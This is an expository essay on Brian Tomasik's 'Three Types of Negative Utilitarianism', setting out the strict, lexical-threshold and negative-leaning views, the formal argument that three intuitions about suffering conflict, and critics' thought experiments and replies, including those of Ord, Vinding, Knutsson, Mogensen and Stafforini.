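# Brian Tomasik's "Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism" and the ethics behind suffering-risk work

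## The essay's argument: three intuitions that cannot all be true

*Three types of negative utilitarianism* (2013) is a short essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of reducing suffering. He takes three beliefs about pain and happiness, each plausible to many people, and shows that under his assumptions they cannot all be true. Rejecting each one leads to a different moral view that puts suffering first. In the same year, Tomasik co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies risks of suffering on an astronomical scale (s-risks). The essay matters to people in that field because their judgment of a future with vast happiness and some torture depends on whether happiness can make up for torture at all and, if so, how much happiness that takes.

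The debate takes place mostly within utilitarianism, the family of theories on which the right act is the one with the best consequences for well-being. Classical utilitarianism holds that we should maximise happiness minus suffering, with equal amounts of each counting equally. Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views, utilitarian or not, that give reducing suffering special priority. In an introduction to it, Knutsson and Vinding include views on which injustice is also bad, and views on which happiness has some moral role but reducing suffering is generally most important. Negative utilitarianism is a leading member of this family. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, traces the idea to remarks by Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and the name to a reply that R. N. Smart published in 1958. Ord notes that Popper meant only a rule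 of thumb for public policy.

### The three views

Strict negative utilitarianism, which Tomasik calls just "negative utilitarianism", is the view that suffering is bad, happiness is neutral, and we should minimise total suffering.

Lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism holds that suffering above some intensity is worse than any amount of milder suffering, and that no amount of happiness outweighs it. This kind of priority is called lexical because it works like dictionary order, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Tomasik's example is the brazen bull, a hollow bronze statue for roasting people alive. One minute inside it might be worse than any number of stubbed toes. He allows that there may be several such thresholds.

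On the negative-leaning view, also known as weak negative utilitarianism, suffering counts for vastly more than happiness, but enough happiness could outweigh any suffering. It might take millions of years of happy life to outweigh a minute in the brazen bull. This view differs from classical utilitarianism in its exchange rate, the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering.

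### The contradiction

Tomasik starts from total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the values of everyone's experiences. He assumes this value grows linearly with the number of experience-moments, so a thousand identical moments of pain are a thousand times as bad as one, whether they occur in one life or across a thousand. He also assumes numbers can represent how bad each outcome is. Real numbers are usually enough, but for lexical rankings he allows hyperreal numbers, which also include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Either way, all outcomes fall in a single transitive order, so if a burn is worse than a headache, and a headache worse than an itch, the burn must also be worse than the itch.

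The three intuitions are these:

- Happiness can outweigh small pains. Tomasik would accept mild nausea in exchange for extra days with a good friend.
- No pain is infinitely worse than any other. A series of small steps, each adding a finite amount of badness, seems to lead from any mild pain to any intense one.
- No amount of happiness outweighs a day in hell. By hell he means something like drowning in lava for a whole day with the capacity for pain intact. He would refuse it for any number of days in heaven, since he would not be around to miss heaven if he never existed.

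An example with made-up numbers shows why the three intuitions conflict. Suppose two happy days outweigh one bout of nausea, and a day in hell is at most a billion times as bad as that bout. By linearity, two billion happy days outweigh a billion bouts of nausea. A billion bouts are at least as bad as the day in hell, so by transitivity, two billion happy days, or about five and a half million years, outweigh the day in hell. Days in heaven are presumably no worse than ordinary happy days, so two billion of them would also outweigh the day in hell, and the third belief in the list is false.

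Let *h* be the goodness of a happy day, *m* the badness of the mild pain and *H* the badness of the day in hell. Suppose *k* happy days outweigh one mild pain (*kh* > *m*), and *N* mild pains are at least as bad as the day in hell (*Nm* ≥ *H*). Then *kNh* > *Nm* ≥ *H*, so *kN* happy days outweigh the day in hell. Whatever the particular figures, *kN* is finite as long as *k* and *N* are.

A reader can escape the contradiction by denying one of the argument's assumptions. Suppose each further happy day were worth half as much as the one before. The total would then never reach the value of two first days, and a day in hell could be bad enough that no amount of happiness would outweigh it, even if every pain were only finitely worse than every other. Tomasik rejects this option in the discussion under *Am I NLU or NU?* (2013), the forum post that grew into the essay (the initials stand for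 negative-leaning utilitarian and negative utilitarian). He objects that if value were not linear, the badness of a murder would depend on how many murders had already happened, perhaps elsewhere in the universe, and that any particular curve would look ad hoc. In a footnote, Tomasik (2013) mentions that the philosopher Larry Temkin rejects transitivity in response to arguments of this kind, but Tomasik dismisses that solution as too absurd to consider.

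The argument also moves from the personal to the impersonal. The intuitions about nausea and hell concern what Tomasik would accept for himself, whereas the three views concern what is good overall, including cases where one person suffers and another is happy. When a forum member raised a version of this worry, Tomasik replied that his preferences about his own life "may be a decent guide" to what he should want for others, in the spirit of the Golden Rule. The move is easy for a total utilitarian, who adds up moments regardless of whose they are, but harder for a reader who thinks it matters who suffers and who benefits.

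### What follows from giving up each belief

Suppose someone denies that happiness can outweigh small pains but keeps the other two beliefs. If happiness could outweigh even one kind of pain, enough happiness could also outweigh the day in hell, because the ratios between pains are finite. This person believes nothing can outweigh the day in hell, so they must conclude that happiness can't outweigh any pain, even a pinprick. Tomasik identifies this view with strict negative utilitarianism.

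The argument does not quite establish strict negative utilitarianism, which holds that happiness is neutral. Happiness could have some value even if it can never outweigh pain. Consider a view that ranks outcomes by total suffering and uses happiness only to break ties. On this view, happiness never outweighs a pinprick, no pain is infinitely worse than another, and no amount of time in heaven makes up for a day in hell. But if a joyful world and a dull one contain the same suffering, the joyful one ranks higher, whereas a strict negative utilitarian would be indifferent between them. Hyperreal numbers can represent the tie-breaking view by giving each happy day an infinitely small value.

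Tomasik came close to this point the day after his forum post, when he wrote that dropping the belief about small pains makes hell only "lexically worse than pleasures", which leaves room for pleasures to have some value of their own. His case for neutrality rests on a different claim, made in the original post. He refuses to accept a pinprick in exchange for heaven because he does not regard heaven as morally good, however wonderful it feels to those in it, and sees no need to create it from nothing. One can accept the whole derivation and still reject the premise that heaven is not morally good.

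Someone who instead gives up the intuition that pains are finite arrives at the lexical-threshold view. The day in hell is then infinitely worse than nausea, so no finite *N* exists and the calculation above cannot be done. In the forum thread, Tomasik describes a way to write such an ordering, which he credits to a Facebook commenter called Karn. The intensities of suffering are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the badness of *k* organisms suffering at intensity *i* is *k* × ω^*i*, where ω is an infinite number. A trillion organisms suffering at intensity 3 is then less bad than one organism suffering at intensity 4. This puts a threshold between every two neighbouring levels, though Tomasik needs only one. The scheme covers only suffering, so the belief about hell is still needed to rule out an infinitely great happiness that could outweigh it.

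The remaining option is to accept that enough happiness would outweigh a day in hell. For Tomasik this yields the negative-leaning view, but a classical utilitarian accepts the same thing. The contradiction doesn't determine how much happiness is enough, so the extra weight on suffering needs some other basis. My two billion happy days would be far too few by the standard of his brazen bull example, where outweighing a single minute might take millions of years. In the thread, Tomasik called the negative-leaning view "just classical utilitarianism" with different numbers, because amounts of happiness and suffering are not objective quantities and everyone has to choose values for them. Pablo Stafforini, another forum member, disagreed. He said it is an open question whether some pleasure objectively matches a given pain in intensity, and if one does, weighting the pain more heavily is arbitrary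 in a way that classical utilitarianism is not. Whether the negative-leaning view is a rival to classical utilitarianism or a version of it therefore depends on whether such matches exist.

### Other ways of dividing the field

Ord had posted his own classification on 28 February 2013, a little over three weeks before Tomasik's forum post. His four types match Tomasik's three except for the gap just described.

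| Ord's type | What happiness can do | Tomasik's counterpart | Belief to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Nothing | Strict negative utilitarianism | Happiness can outweigh small pains |
| Lexical | Break ties when suffering is equal | None | Happiness can outweigh small pains |
| Lexical threshold | Outweigh suffering below some threshold | Lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism | No pain is infinitely worse than another |
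| Weak | Outweigh any suffering, at an unfavourable rate | Negative-leaning utilitarianism | No happiness outweighs a day in hell |

The lower rows also match only loosely. Ord defines the threshold as an *amount* of suffering that no happiness can outweigh, so enough pinpricks might cross it. Tomasik's threshold is a level of intensity, and it separates severe suffering from both milder suffering and happiness. Ord's weak type includes anyone who gives suffering more weight than happiness, even only twice as much, whereas Tomasik means vastly more weight. Ord rejects all four types, and expects that his objection to the absolute type would move nearly all its supporters at least as far as the lexical type.

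He distinguishes negative utilitarianism from two positions that resemble it. Some classical utilitarians believe that suffering exceeds happiness in all or most human lives. Others believe only that relieving suffering is the more effective way to do good in many common cases. Both groups may act much like negative utilitarians, but they hold that happiness and suffering count equally, and their priorities would change if the facts changed. Ord finds the second position perfectly reasonable.

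Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) had already distinguished sixteen kinds of negative utilitarianism in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, a study of the ethics of energy use. Their main division is between strong negativism, which gives all the weight to suffering, and weak negativism, which gives happiness some weight but suffering more. Weak negativism in turn has lexical and weighted forms. The meaning of "weak" varies in this literature, since Arrhenius and Bykvist apply it to the tie-breaking view and Ord does not. They also separate two questions that Tomasik's total utilitarianism treats as one: whether happiness in one part of a life can compensate for suffering in another part, and whether one person's happiness can compensate for another person's suffering. One of their cases is a uranium mine that gives cancer to a few people nearby while slightly benefiting a great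 many electricity consumers.

### From forum post to essay

*Am I NLU or NU?*, the original version of the essay, appeared on the utilitarian discussion forum Felicifia on 23 March 2013. In it Tomasik listed four intuitions: linearity, continuity, the acceptability of small pains, and the refusal of a day in hell. He refused to give up linearity because he found it more obvious than the rest, and the later essay assumes it. He credits MichaelExe with pointing out a major flaw in the original version.

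Tomasik first stated continuity as the claim that for any intensity of suffering *S*, there is a slightly lower intensity *S′* and a number *C* such that *C* instances of *S′* are worse than one of *S*. Taken literally, this is compatible with a threshold. If every pain above 800 on some intensity scale were infinitely worse than every pain at 800 or below, one could still descend from 1,000 to 900, 850, 825 and so on, halving the distance to 800 each time and never reaching it. Every pain along the way would have a slightly milder neighbour that was only finitely less bad. In the essay, Tomasik instead asserts that no pain is infinitely worse than any other, and supports this with a finite series of steps, which rules out such a descent.

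In August 2016 Tomasik still called the middle view "threshold" negative utilitarianism. In a later revision he renamed it "lexical-threshold" and added a section on the continuum fallacy, the mistake of concluding that two things do not differ because a series of gradual steps connects them. Unbearable pain and barely noticeable pain plainly do differ. To show that the boundary could even be sharp, he imagines offering a person a large reward for enduring a minute in hot water, with a button that ends the pain and forfeits the reward. A deterministic simulation of the person would show whether they press the button at each whole-number temperature from 40 to 150°C. The pattern might be irregular, with the person pressing at 55, 57 and 58 degrees and then at everything above 60. A different reward or a different person would move the boundary. Tomasik concedes that a believer in thresholds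 would eventually have to pick a threshold.

### Why Tomasik does not choose

Tomasik finds it hard to reject any of the three intuitions. Small pains seem fine to him, and he would rather have good moments with friends than not exist, but this desire is weak and he suspects that already existing biases it. A sequence of burns, each slightly cooler and longer than the last, supports the finitude of pains, but the brain may switch to quite different dynamics at some point in the sequence. The obvious objection to his refusal of hell is "scope neglect", the failure of feelings to keep up with large numbers. He grants that this objection may be right, but he still refuses after thinking about it.

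Another forum member, writing as Hedonic Treader, told Tomasik to drop the belief about hell, because neurons fire at finite rates and so the intensity of pain must be finite. Tomasik answered that firing rates do not dictate the numbers we assign to experiences when we judge how bad they are. His answer leaves room for the lexical-threshold view, but it makes the threshold a matter of judgement.

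Giving up the belief about small pains removes the contradiction, but a similar conflict comes back in "Torture vs. Dust Specks", a thought experiment that compares the prolonged torture of one person with a speck of dust in the eye for each of an unimaginably large number of people. Because that case involves no happiness, Tomasik leans slightly toward the view that the problem probably lies with finitude or with hell. This inference is weaker than it looks, because his belief about hell, as he words it, concerns only happiness, and a strict negative utilitarian can consistently reply that enough specks are worse than the torture. The conflict returns only for people who also think that no number of trivial pains adds up to an extreme one.

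His view was unsettled throughout the thread. In the first post he described himself as a tentative negative utilitarian. On 2 May 2013 he proposed a threshold somewhere between headaches and the brazen bull, but about an hour later he was doubting it, because an immense number of days with a headache began to seem unbearable too. Four days later he observed that such a threshold amounts in practice to the negative-leaning view unless continuity really does break. In March 2014 he was considering another idea, that the smallest pains are not bad at all. A speck of dust would then have zero badness, so no number of specks could be as bad as a day in hell.

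Tomasik does not find the inconsistency surprising. He describes his brain as a jumble of impulses and subroutines, and in the forum post he adds that there was no reason for evolution to produce a globally consistent set of intuitions in people. He still felt that he ought to make his intuitions consistent, but did not know which one to abandon. He thought he could leave the question open because, in his view, all three positions imply roughly the same actions.

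## Thought experiments against the strict and threshold views, and the replies

Critics object that the strict view gives happiness no weight, and that the threshold view seems to need a break somewhere between mild and extreme pain. Their thought experiments are simple, and many replies depend on exactly what the reader is supposed to imagine.

### Objections to the strict view

Ord imagines a utopia full of love and joy in which one inhabitant pricks a thumb on a rose thorn but finds that the smell of the rose already outweighs the pain. If preventing the prick required reducing everyone to lives whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes, a strict negative utilitarian would have to do it, because the change removes some suffering and the lost happiness counts for nothing. Using happiness to break ties would not avoid this result, since the two worlds contain different amounts of suffering.

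Tomasik claims that heaven is morally neutral, so it can't outweigh even a tiny evil such as a pinprick. On this account, the strict view doesn't have to treat the pinprick as a catastrophe, which would look absurd.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Magnus Vinding objects to Ord's starting point. Ord begins inside the utopia, so choosing the painless world means destroying something people have. Vinding instead starts with no world and compares creating blissful people, one of whom pricks a thumb, with creating untroubled people who never feel bored or disappointed. He sees nothing clearly wrong with creating the untroubled people. His version removes any part of the intuition that was about loss. Readers who would still create the blissful people disagree with the strict view itself, which gives them no reason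 to prefer bliss even if nobody pricks a thumb.

The best-known objection comes from R. N. Smart's 1958 reply to Popper. Smart argued that a strict negative utilitarian should support destroying the world, even violently, because this would involve less suffering than letting ordinary life continue. Knutsson (2016) answers that classical utilitarianism faces a parallel case, the Replacement Argument, in which it cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if they are replaced by equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. Negative utilitarians can use any defence that classical utilitarians give. Knutsson develops this reply in a separate paper, *The World Destruction Argument*.

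The parallel holds in principle, but the two theories justify the killing under different conditions. Classical utilitarianism justifies it if the replacements would be happy enough, or if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. Strict negative utilitarianism justifies it whenever the future would otherwise contain more suffering than the killing would cause, which is true of almost any future with people in it. Vinding notes that several negative utilitarians deny that their view recommends destruction in practice, and that people who give suffering priority can also hold other values that forbid it. Those other values protect suffering-focused ethics in general from the objection, but someone who cares only about minimising suffering cannot appeal to them.

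Ord relies most on what he calls the worse-for-everyone argument. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, where a unit measures how much an experience contributes to a person's well-being. The trade leaves each person 5 units better off. A strict negative utilitarian must still oppose it, and so must anyone who gives suffering more than twice the weight of happiness. Ord thinks people make such trades all the time, such as when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time.

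Vinding replies that most real trades of this kind reduce other suffering. Exercise prevents ill health, and sprinting for a bus spares the runner embarrassment and regret. Knutsson adds that a healthy runner may not be suffering at all. These replies deal with the everyday examples, but Ord's 5-for-10 case stipulates a pure trade of suffering for happiness. For that case, Vinding asks the reader to check that nobody would suffer from missing the 10 units. He then denies that happy moments can compensate for moments of suffering, and offers a reversed case in which everyone refuses a trade that a classical utilitarian would have them accept.

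The mirror-image case shows that classical utilitarianism can override people's choices too, but it doesn't make the strict view's verdict on Ord's case more attractive. Tomasik makes a concession on Ord's case in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He says the trade seems "ok and maybe even net good", as long as people endorse it throughout, including while they suffer.

### The burning sequence

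A threshold theorist can let happiness outweigh a pinprick, and so avoids Ord's rose garden. Sequence arguments challenge this view by linking extreme pain to mild pain through small steps. Tomasik starts with 1 day in hell at 1000°C, then takes 10 days at 999°C, 100 days at 998°C, and so on. After 950 steps he reaches 10^950 days at 50°C, which is still uncomfortably hot. (Stored copies of the essay print this as "10950" because they lost the superscript.) For comparison, the universe is about 5 × 10^12 days old.

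Each step seems to make things worse. If each one does, then by transitivity the days at 50°C are worse than the single day at 1000°C. If ten times as many days is too few to make a step worse, the multiplier can be as large as anyone likes.

Suppose *N*₁ days at 999°C are at least as bad as one day at 1000°C, and *N*₂ days at 998°C are at least as bad as one day at 999°C. Then *N*₁ × *N*₂ days at 998°C are at least as bad as one day at 1000°C. Continuing down to 50°C gives a product of 950 numbers, which is finite if each of them is. Someone who thinks no number of days at 50°C could be as bad as one day at 1000°C must therefore hold that at some step no such number exists, so that, for example, one day at 81°C is worse than any number of days at 80°C. The same argument works with steps of a thousandth of a degree, which would put the break between two temperatures that nobody could tell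 apart.

Vinding objects that Ord's version of this argument measures badness in real numbers, which rules out lexical priority from the start. The product argument assumes only that "worse than" is transitive, that any two outcomes can be compared, and that if *N* cooler days are as bad as one hotter day, then 2*N* are as bad as two. Knutsson correctly points out that a threshold theorist need not call the hotter day "infinitely worse", but calling it "worse than any number of cooler days" already commits the theorist to the break.

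### Ways out of the sequence

Tomasik suggests that the brain may switch to different dynamics at some point as the burns get hotter, so that the hotter burns differ in kind from the cooler ones. A sudden switch would give the threshold a natural location, but a gradual one would only produce a new sequence of brains moving by degrees from one state to the other. Even a sudden switch would leave open why it should matter so much morally, since things that differ in kind can still be compared, as water and ice can be by mass.

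His hot-water experiment, in which a person can press a button to end the pain and forfeit a reward, yields sharp boundaries. But it measures what someone will endure for a given reward, which may be a poor guide to how bad the pain is. *A terrible argument for negative utilitarianism*, a blog post directed at another writer's argument, describes Henri Alleg, a journalist who gave the French no information when they tortured him. Alleg's pain was bearable by a test of endurance, but few people would conclude that it fell below the threshold. The post also describes a hypothetical brain chip that makes people freeze during intense suffering. They could no longer act to stop the pain, but it would be just as bad.

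Knutsson prefers to say that the threshold is vague. Some people are bald and others are not, although no single hair makes the difference, and extreme and mild pain may be related in the same way. This fits Tomasik's point about the continuum fallacy, that intermediate cases do not abolish the distinction. However, a vague threshold leaves a band of temperatures in which the view gives no definite ranking. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that the threshold cannot be vague, because it cannot be vague whether something is infinitely bad. This objection has less force against Knutsson, who does not describe the threshold in terms of infinite badness.

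The ordinal scheme from the forum thread, in which *k* sufferers at intensity *i* have badness *k* × ω^*i*, is consistent and keeps transitivity by accepting the break. If each degree is its own level of intensity, there are 950 breaks, and one day at 1000°C is worse than any number of days at 999°C, which most people would immediately reject. Grouping degrees into wider levels reduces the number of breaks, but the theorist then has to say where each level begins.

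Temkin argues that sequences like this one give strong reason to reject transitivity, though he also sees strong reason to keep it and does not settle the matter. Someone who rejected it could hold that each stage is worse than the one before, yet the last is not worse than the first. Bentham's Bulldog objects that a person with such preferences will pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C and a third to swap C for B, ending up with the original item and three cents poorer. The blogger also gives an argument, credited to the philosopher Theron Pummer, that does not use transitivity. Some number of days at 1000°C is worse than one day at 1000°C, since two days are worse than one. Anyone who believes in the threshold must deny that any number of days at 50°C would be worse than one day at 1000°C. Somewhere between 50°C and 1000°C, then, there must be two temperatures one degree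 apart where some number of days at the higher one would be worse than one day at 1000°C, but no number of days at the lower one would be. Rejecting transitivity was supposed to avoid this kind of sudden break, but it does not.

### Torture and dust specks

The same structure appears in "Torture vs. Dust Specks", which Eliezer Yudkowsky made well known. In the usual version, the torture lasts 50 years and 3↑↑↑3 people get dust specks, a number written as a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. If every speck is slightly bad and badness adds up, the specks are worse. Strict negative utilitarians and classical utilitarians both have to accept this. A threshold theorist can say that the torture is worse, but must then accept a break somewhere between the two kinds of pain.

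Appealing to vagueness may not even secure that verdict. Tomasik observes that if "unbearable" has no exact boundary, a speck might count as unbearable to a minuscule degree, and 3↑↑↑3 specks would then contain far more unbearable suffering than the torture does. A threshold theorist can answer that vague words do not always apply to everything to some degree, since a man with a full head of hair is not slightly bald.

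Bentham's Bulldog argues that the specks are worse. The main argument takes a torture, makes it imperceptibly milder, inflicts it on 100,000 times as many people, and repeats. Anyone who resists this must also answer a version that varies duration. Ten minutes of some pain is surely less bad than 9 minutes 59 seconds of it for each of 100,000 people, and the same step can be repeated until each pain lasts one second. Each one-second pain can then be replaced with ten minutes of a slightly milder pain, and the argument can start again at the lower intensity.

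Another of the blogger's arguments, adapted from the philosopher Michael Huemer, compares sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe with a tiny chance, 1 in *N*, of preventing one torture. Sparing the toes seems better. Now suppose the same choice arises in *N* galaxies, and what happens in one doesn't affect which option is better in another. Sparing the toes is then better everywhere, even though taking the chance everywhere would prevent one torture on average. A threshold theorist who rejects this conclusion must say either that even the tiniest chance of preventing torture matters more than everyone's stubbed toes, or that the value of a gamble depends on gambles in distant galaxies. Both are hard to believe. Because this argument doesn't depend on small differences in pain, the threshold theorist can't answer it by appealing to a sudden switch in the brain.

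A commenter on the post replied that a trillion radio waves will never displace an electron, though a single gamma ray can, and that torture and dust specks activate different nerve fibres. This explains why specks never add up to *agony*, but utilitarians claim that they add up to something worse, and examples from physics cannot settle that.

### Consent-based negative utilitarianism

Tomasik's later proposal, consent-based negative utilitarianism, sets the threshold by the sufferer's own judgment. Suffering cannot be outweighed when the person undergoing it, at that moment, rejects the trade. Suppose someone agrees to a painful ten-minute ordeal for a later reward. They still think the reward is worth it for 9.5 minutes, but during the worst half-minute they are so terrified that they wish they had never agreed. A consent-based negative utilitarian opposes the deal because of that half-minute.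 Tomasik treats each moment of a person's life as something like a separate individual, so in his view the willing moments have no right to impose agony on the unwilling ones.

The proposal permits Ord's 5-for-10 trade if everyone endorses it throughout. Ord also objected that a threshold view could allow trades below the threshold only by introducing a "particularly odd kind of discontinuity". Tomasik replies that his threshold falls naturally at the point where a person stops accepting the suffering. The burning sequence still applies, since one more degree may turn acceptance into refusal, but the person's refusal is a reason to put the threshold there, while a line drawn at 81°C has no such reason.

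It is less clear why refusal should always win. Tomasik concedes that the happy moments could also complain about moments that would have prevented their existence, and he considers every way of weighing such conflicts arbitrary. On the strict version, creating 100 people is wrong if 99 would be glad to exist and one would not. He finds it too strict to condemn an otherwise good life for a brief mood, and describes a weaker version in which refusal no longer always wins, because enough strong endorsement can outweigh rare and mild refusals.

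Infants and animals are harder cases, because they can't be asked whether their pain is worth it and may be unable to consider the question. Tomasik suggests that a fish in pain may simply want the pain to stop, which would seem to count as refusal. But then almost no pain in a fish could be compensated, while a much worse pain in a reflective adult could be. If the fish's reaction does not count as refusal, even its agony gets no special protection. Tomasik is also unsure about creatures in constant agony who still prefer to exist. He considers saying that some part of their brain refuses, but admits that the same is presumably true of everyone's brain at any given moment.

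### An argument for a threshold

Tomasik reaches the threshold view partly because he would not accept a day in hell for any amount of happiness. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches it without that premise. His version concerns whole lives and holds that a certain kind of tortured life is so bad that adding even one makes an outcome worse, however many good lives are added with it.

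He assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that it does not depend on people who are in both populations. He then adds two claims about value:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living.
- Enough bad lives outweigh any set of good lives, even if each bad life is only just not worth living.

Suppose ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If one tortured life were no worse than *k* slightly bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion × *k* slightly bad ones, which contradicts that claim. So one tortured life is also worse than any number of slightly bad lives. For any set of good lives, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs it. One tortured life is worse than that many slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

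Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. Some future life will almost certainly be bad enough to cross the threshold, so it would apparently be better if nobody else ever came to exist. One could avoid this implication by setting the threshold so low that perhaps no life will ever reach it. Also, ranking outcomes does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do. Mogensen still expects many readers to find the implication unacceptable.

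Rejecting a premise also has unwelcome implications. Without the assumption that all populations are comparable, it still follows that ten billion tortured lives outweigh any number of good ones, and ten billion is a tiny fraction of the 10^28 future people in one estimate Mogensen cites. Someone who rejects the claim about torture will naturally accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Rejecting the claim about good lives means accepting that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen thinks this last option deserves more attention than it has received. However, the claim about torture already places a lexical break among bad lives, so a reader convinced by the burning sequence will reject that claim.

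### Just above and just below the threshold

Johan Gustafsson's draft paper *Against Negative Utilitarianism* presents a thought experiment against each view, and Vinding quotes both in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. The one against the strict view compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone enjoys a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person is tortured for a century while everyone else lives without pleasure or pain. If the population is large enough, the second outcome is better on the strict view, because the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture.

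Vinding replies that the problem comes from adding up pinpricks. Without the bliss, classical utilitarianism also chooses the torture. He also constructs cases in which classical utilitarianism accepts a century of torture for one person so that many others can have tiny pleasures. This is a good defence of threshold views, but the strict view still chooses the torture in Gustafsson's original case, where classical utilitarianism does not.

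Gustafsson argues against threshold views by comparing two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss, but one person also feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the second, everyone has a century of almost severe pain. Threshold views imply that the second outcome is better. Vinding replies that nearly every theory has a similar break. Classical utilitarians, for example, think one barely noticeable pain is worse than any number of neutral experiences. But neutral experiences have no badness to add up, whereas everyone in Gustafsson's second outcome suffers for a hundred years. Vinding's better reply is that a threshold need not be sharp. If the threshold is vague, there is no mildest severe pain for the example to use.

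In 2025 another defender of thresholds tried to make the break less abrupt by proposing that the happiness needed to compensate for a pain grows without limit as the pain approaches the threshold. Pains just below the threshold may then require more happy lives than anyone could count. One critic replied with a choice between two packages. The first contains 70 years of suffering that nothing can outweigh, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. The second shortens the 70 years by one hour, but all the humans and pigs then live in suffering just below the threshold. The proposal seems to imply that the second package is better, because it contains an hour less of the worst suffering.

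The defender called this kind of case the best objection to the view, and became more inclined to think that the claim about suffering was wrong. The defender still hoped that pains on either side of the threshold might feel radically different even when their physical causes are almost the same, but conceded that if they feel nearly the same, the example more or less refutes the view.

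## Whether intuitions about extreme suffering can be trusted

Tomasik refuses a day in hell because of how hell and heaven compare in his imagination. In May and June 2013 Pablo Stafforini argued in the forum thread that people can't make this comparison fairly, because the worst pains they can remember or imagine are far more intense than the greatest pleasures. If Stafforini is right, Tomasik pictures something close to real torture, but a much weaker bliss than the one he is supposed to weigh against it.

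### The drink that dulls taste

Stafforini took his evolutionary explanation of the gap from Carl Shulman, who had already pressed the objection on Tomasik. As Tomasik (2015) summarises it in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, the worst single event for an animal is to lose all its future chances of reproducing at once. The best is some chance of starting one pregnancy, or a quick gain in status that may attract mates later. Since the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, we should expect the worst pains to be stronger than the best pleasures. This reasoning applies to evolved animals, and a mind built in some other way might not have the same asymmetry.

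Tomasik first answered that evolution also explains our dislike of suffering, and that this doesn't discredit it. Stafforini agreed that an explanation debunks a belief only if it undermines our reasons for thinking the belief true. He said evolution plays a secondary role here, and the main problem is that we picture one side of the comparison wrongly.

He illustrated this with food. Suppose you try two foods and decide how much of one you would want in exchange for the other. A friend then tells you that a drink you had before tasting one of them dulled your sense of sweetness and umami. Even if your tastes are up to you, you should revise the exchange rate, because you set it on the assumption that you had tasted both foods properly.

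Tomasik replied in June that he will be drinking this beverage for the rest of his life, "so I want to act in accordance with what it tells me". He quoted Paul Christiano, who is happier to accept values that depend on his biology than ones that depend on his childhood, and least happy with ones that depend on his current blood sugar. By that ranking, Tomasik's weighting of suffering is among the most secure values, because it comes from his genes. If a machine made him feel that its pleasure was worth going to hell for, he would regard that as losing his values. Stafforini countered that many illusions are genetic too. For example, people judge a past episode by its most intense and final moments and largely ignore how long it lasted, but someone who learns about this bias tries to correct for it.

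Stafforini and Tomasik were partly arguing about different claims, since Stafforini was criticizing the picture of happiness behind the judgment, while Tomasik was defending the weight he would give suffering even if that picture were accurate. Tomasik said that even if minds that could feel both the worst suffering and the best happiness reported that they were equally strong, he would still think the suffering was more bad than the happiness was good. The drink example doesn't count against that weighting, because it only shows that we should redo the comparison after tasting both foods properly. But Tomasik can't support the weighting by citing how strongly he recoils from hell when he imagines it beside heaven, because that reaction may come from the faulty comparison.

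In his 2015 essay, Tomasik looks for other support. He now accepts that in evolved animals the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, but he thinks a different mind could feel pleasure as strong as torture. He imagines a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the bliss roughly matching the torture, and finds it obvious that nobody should press it. If such bliss is too hard to imagine, he suggests scaling both experiences down until we can imagine them, and he suspects that many people would still refuse. The milder version would be a good test of Stafforini's explanation but weaker evidence about torture, because people might refuse it only because one person suffers while others benefit.

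Memory can also mislead us in the opposite direction. Tomasik points out that people who have been through intense suffering may forget how severe it was. Correcting for the limits of imagination could therefore raise the weight we give to suffering as well as lower it, and Stafforini's argument doesn't establish how large either correction should be.

### Whether happiness and suffering share a scale

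Stafforini's argument assumes that a pleasure can be as intense as a pain. Tomasik said he could compare the intensity of a pain and a pleasure only by asking how he would trade them, and that is already a moral question. Stafforini compared intensity to brightness and loudness. We can say that one sound is roughly twice as loud as another, or ask whether a shade of red is as bright as a shade of yellow, even if we care about neither. He cited S. S. Stevens's work on perception as evidence that ordinary people make such estimates without much difficulty, even across different senses.

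Tomasik eventually conceded that we can compare any two things in some chosen respect, as when we say an apple is softer or redder than a rock. But he held that no such comparison determines how much two experiences matter morally unless we decide that it should. Stafforini replied that utilitarians who care about pleasure and pain already care about their intensity, so for them intensity isn't an arbitrary measure like redness.

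A shared scale would also need a zero point. Tomasik (2015) describes a simple learning program whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a pleasure 0.2 above it can offset a pain 0.2 below it. If 1 is neutral, most of the program's experiences count as suffering, although nothing in the program has changed. Popper had similar doubts long before, criticising utilitarians for treating degrees of pain as negative degrees of pleasure in a passage quoted by the Center for Reducing Suffering.

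If no pleasure objectively matches a given pain, the negative-leaning view is only a version of classical utilitarianism, a difficulty that Simon Knutsson has raised for weak negative views in general. But "equal amounts" of happiness and suffering would then mean nothing until somebody chose the units, so classical utilitarians' exchange rate would be no less arbitrary than Tomasik's. Stafforini could also no longer rely on his premise that our worst pains are more intense than our best pleasures.

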